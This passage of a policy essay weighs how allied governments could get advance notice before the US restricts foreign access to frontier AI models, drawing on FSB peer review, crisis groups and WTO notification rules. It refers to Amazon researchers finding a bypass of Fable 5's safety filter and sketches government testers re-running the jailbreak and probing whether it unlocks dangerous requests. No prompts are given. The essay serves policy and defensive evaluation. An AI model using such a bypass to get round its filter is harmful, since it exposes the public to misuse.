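Britain takes over the G20 in 2027 and may be more receptive. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that his proposed Manchester Compact would call for incident reporting and independent safety checks. Neither measure would require a government to warn others before restricting access.

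One problem with a US-led coalition is that its leader would be the government whose decisions allies most want to hear about. Amodei and Hassabis, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposed at the Evian lunch that the United States lead a group of countries in shaping international AI rules, according to two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Carney reportedly said that Washington could take the lead. In July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulation. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*).

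American leadership would make it more likely that the US government takes part, which no other proposal has managed. But if the coalition sets technical standards and its leader can still cut off members overnight, the allies would be in the same position as on 12 June. The allies could make prior notice of a cutoff a condition of joining. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advises G7 leaders to accept the companies' offer of common standards only with changes, including a role for governments and civil society and a way to enforce the results. A notice rule that also binds the leader would fit that advice.

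The Call for Control has the widest support. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) first listed 20 countries and the European Commission as signatories. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories want companies to adopt mandatory pre-deployment testing and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

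That last idea is the closest any of the four comes to consultation, because a worrying test result would automatically bring governments together. But the trigger is a model's capability, not a government's plan to restrict the model. The signatories mention access only in general terms, when they warn against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Of the Network's ten members, Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore were on the first list, while the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were not.

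The Paris Call is narrower, but Anthropic and OpenAI support it. According to the Prime Minister of Canada, its signatories promised, besides the incident alerts, to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. An incident alert reports what a model has already done. It might have brought news of the Medicare breach sooner, though Australia is not among the original signatories. Amazon's bypass might not have counted as an incident, since the researchers are not known to have harmed anyone.

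The companies could still make the alerts more useful by reporting any order that cuts off foreign users. If Anthropic had alerted partner governments when US officials first called it on 12 June, those governments would have had about four hours' warning without help from the US government. But US officials could forbid such alerts, and a company in a dispute with its own government might not want to send them.

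### What transfers from finance

The G20 created the FSB after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders, as Martin (2026) recalls in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from about 25 jurisdictions. Its charter creates no legal obligations, but members commit to applying international standards and to undergoing peer reviews of how well they do so, which the FSB publishes. A member that falls behind pays no fine but has to explain itself to colleagues it will meet again in a few months.

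Peer review would suit a duty to give notice, because compliance is easy to check. Once a year, governments could list every restriction on foreign access and record when they told partners, what reasons they gave and whether they claimed an emergency. Reviewers would mostly compare the times of messages, which is much easier than judging whether a country supervises its banks well.

Peer pressure has limits, especially with the largest members. The United States missed the January 2023 deadline for the final part of Basel III, the international bank capital rules, and remained an influential member of the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The imbalance is greater in AI because most of the leading models come from one country. In banking, many countries have large banks whose failure would hurt the others, so each has a reason to cooperate.

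Canada's plan also differs from the FSB, the body it is modeled on. The FSB leaves bank inspections to national supervisors. A board that evaluated frontier models itself would need expert testers, computing power and access to developers' secrets, all of which the best institutes already have. A closer copy of the FSB would leave testing to the institutes, agree on common rules for them and check that governments followed those rules.

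Crisis management groups, another practice from finance, fit the June problem better than the board itself. For each of the largest international banks, the home country's authorities and the main foreign ones form a group and agree in advance who will share what in an emergency. The Swiss authorities worked with American and British counterparts in such a group before Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, and the Swiss government still made the final decision. Governments could form a similar group for each leading AI developer. The group for Anthropic might include CAISI, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and the Japanese institute. It could agree in advance on contacts, secrecy rules and a plan for an abrupt loss of foreign access.

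The FSB might host a first version for banks. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, cautioned G20 ministers about frontier AI in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). He warned that their countries lack systems to manage the deployment of advanced models, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026). The United States already belongs to the FSB, so using it would avoid creating the kind of new body that Washington opposes. However, a warning sent through financial regulators would reach banks but not hospitals.

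### The trade rule for urgent cases

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a more precise rule about warning other countries. Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers mandatory product requirements, such as safety rules for toys or batteries. Members must follow a set procedure if a planned rule departs from international standards, or no such standard exists, and the rule could significantly affect trade:

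1. The member notifies the others through the WTO secretariat while it can still change the draft.
2. It supplies the text to any member that asks.
3. It allows a reasonable time for written comments, for which the members have recommended at least 60 days.
4. It discusses the comments on request and takes them into account.

The member government may then adopt the rule even if every other member objects. Governments send more than 4,000 of these notifications a year, so early warning can become routine.

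The agreement also lets a member skip the steps and adopt a rule at once when it faces an urgent problem of safety, health, environmental protection or national security. The member must then immediately notify the others and explain the rule's aim and the urgent problem. It must still accept comments and discuss them afterwards.

The legal text would not have helped in June because it covers requirements for goods, not licence conditions on who may use an online service. WTO members can also withhold information if they consider its disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. Notifications are public and go to all 166 members, including China and Russia, so they are unsuitable for describing a bypass that has not been fixed. Sixty days is also a long time given how quickly AI changes.

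The sequence would still work well for a small group of allies, who could agree to warn one another by default, allow immediate action in an emergency and require an explanation shortly afterwards. Including the exception makes the rule easier to accept, because no government has to promise to wait during an attack.

### An illustration: 12 June with 72 hours' notice

In the following example, Amazon's report, the two models and the government's call to Anthropic are real, but the notice and everything that follows from it are invented. The working times are assumptions.

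At 1 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, US officials tell Anthropic and partner institutes simultaneously that they plan to restrict foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 1 pm on Monday. It is 6 pm in London, 2 am on Saturday in Tokyo and 3 am in Canberra, so each institute needs a duty officer who answers the phone at night. An email to a public inbox, like the one OpenAI sent about Medicare, could take most of the weekend to reach the right person.

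Developers can change their models while a decision is pending. Anthropic temporarily widens Fable 5's filter to cover every request about finding or exploiting software flaws. Many programmers with legitimate uses lose a useful function for the weekend, but the disputed ability is much harder to access.

| Recipient | What it receives on Friday | Its task |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI | Amazon's full report, including the prompts | Repeat the tests |
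| The eight other Network members, and one official each in Germany and Italy | The models' names, the general risk, the planned order and the deadline | Find out which essential services use the models and prepare to switch |
| Anthropic | The allegation and the planned order, in writing | Widen the filter, give testers access and search its logs for similar requests |
| The public | Nothing until the government decides | None |

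US officials would need permission from Amazon and Anthropic to send the report to London. The institutes would also need clear authority to brief their own ministers, since a testing body can't move a hospital's work to another model.

By Saturday evening, the two teams have repeated Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and tried the same requests on weaker models. This is the most important comparison, because it shows whether the bypass gives an attacker anything new. Anthropic made the comparison in June, but the same result from two government teams would have been more persuasive.

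On Sunday the two teams test whether the method also unlocks clearly dangerous requests. They divide 300 of these between them, and none gets through. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The teams can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, provided the requests are independent and typical of what an attacker would try. A single team with time for only 60 requests could rule out rates above about 5%, but no lower. Sharing the work gives the institutes stronger evidence in the same weekend, though an attacker who can try thousands of times might still succeed at a rate below 1%.

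Seventy-two hours is too short for much else. The teams couldn't search thoroughly for a universal jailbreak, repeat the work in ten languages or study how much the method helps a beginner. They would need Anthropic's logs and secret intelligence, rather than tests, to tell whether a Chinese-linked group had already used the method.

| What the teams find by Monday | A narrower measure |
|---|---|
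| Weaker models provide the same help | No order; Anthropic repairs the filter and CAISI checks it |
| The method gives real extra help, but only with software flaws | Keep that function off except for vetted organisations, including allied security teams |
| The method unlocks many kinds of dangerous request | Withdraw Fable 5 for everyone and keep Mythos 5 for vetted organisations |

None of these measures depends on a user's nationality, which Anthropic had no quick way to check. Officials might still insist on a nationality rule, perhaps because they mainly fear foreign military intelligence. Anthropic would then have had three days to start separating users while allied governments prepared. The deadline would have fallen on the first day of the Evian summit, where the leaders could have discussed the order before it took effect.

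Suppose instead that on Saturday morning Anthropic finds hostile hackers using the method against a hospital. The government stops waiting and restricts the models at once. Within an hour it tells the same partners what it has done, why it couldn't wait and which signs of an attack to look for in their own systems. Within three days it sends a written explanation. The restriction expires after 14 days unless officials consult the partners and renew it.

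If that emergency rule had applied to the real order, the 14 days would have ended on 26 June, the day Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for American organisations only. He could still have treated allies differently, but he would have had to give them a reason.

### Leaks and lost time

A leak about an unrepaired bypass could help attackers, but in the example only two institutes receive the prompts. A leak from any of the others would reveal that the US government was worried about a model and might restrict it, which would be embarrassing and could start a rush to use the model. That risk is tolerable when the model runs on the developer's own servers with a temporary filter in place. Governments should not give advance notice when an open-weight model is about to be withheld, because a leak would be much worse if anyone could download a copy before the deadline.

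The secret was also less closely held in June than it might seem, since at least six companies had contacted the US government by Friday morning. If officials could manage that many companies with interests of their own, they could probably have trusted a few vetted testers in London.

Delay is a more serious worry, because an attacker can do a lot in three days. The interim filter and the emergency exception address most of this concern. But the deciding government judges for itself what counts as an emergency, so a government that dislikes consulting could claim one every time. Annual peer review would reveal this pattern but would not stop it.

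Acting without warning carries risks as well. Martin reported that Bailey's August letter told banks and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Bailey was writing about cyber risk, but the sudden loss of a widely used model could cause the same kind of disruption. The safety argument for giving a few days' notice grows stronger as more organisations rely on frontier models.

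### Allies with something to sell

Allied governments would have their own interests in the decision. Cohere is based in Canada and Mistral in France, and both could gain customers if an American competitor went offline. A ministry might tip off a national company, or oppose any restriction because its country's banks wanted the model. Britain asked for an exemption within days of the June order.

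The best safeguard is to separate test results from requests for exemptions. During the 72 hours, institutes would send only technical findings, and officials who handle industrial policy would not see the prompts. Diplomats could make requests through another channel. This would make self-interest easier to recognise, though it wouldn't remove it. American decisions have the same problem, since Amazon, whose warning led to the order, invests in Anthropic and develops its own models. Testers from a second country could make a decision based on one company's report easier to defend.

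### Who keeps the final say

The United States is unlikely to accept foreign control over its export decisions, and none of the designs above requires it to. Under prior notice or consultation, it could hear every objection and still issue the same order. WTO members have notified one another of product rules for decades without giving up the right to make them.

If the duty were mutual, the United States would also benefit, because an agreement with the EU would give US officials advance warning of restrictions under the AI Act. To avoid an argument about new institutions, the two sides could begin with a clause in an existing partnership, much as Britain and Canada renewed theirs in October.

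Allies may have the opposite fear, that a warning system will make them comfortable with dependence. The T7, which advises the G7 on behalf of think tanks, warns in *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) that many economies can only choose between "dependency and autarky". It proposes a shared computing cluster for public-interest research as a first step, and has a separate proposal on continuity of access to critical AI. Advance warning can't replace either, because a country that gets three days' notice but has no alternative model still loses the service when the three days are up. However, a warning system can be in place much sooner than a new computing cluster.

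### Countries outside the circle

Any small circle of allies would exclude most of the world. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has called for all countries, including small and developing ones, to shape the rules for technology (Chee, 2026, *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Barbados on 23 November that protections against AI risks remain fragmented. He asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework (allAfrica, 2026, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*).

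A global framework would be fairer, but it is poorly suited to sharing urgent secrets. Details of the exact bypass should stay with two or three institutes, but notice of a planned restriction could go to every partner with a secure contact and a duty officer. If the criteria for joining that wider group were public, Kenya or Singapore could qualify without a G7 invitation. Advice to update a vulnerable program should go to everyone as soon as a fix exists, including countries the United States regards as rivals, because their hospitals may run the same software.
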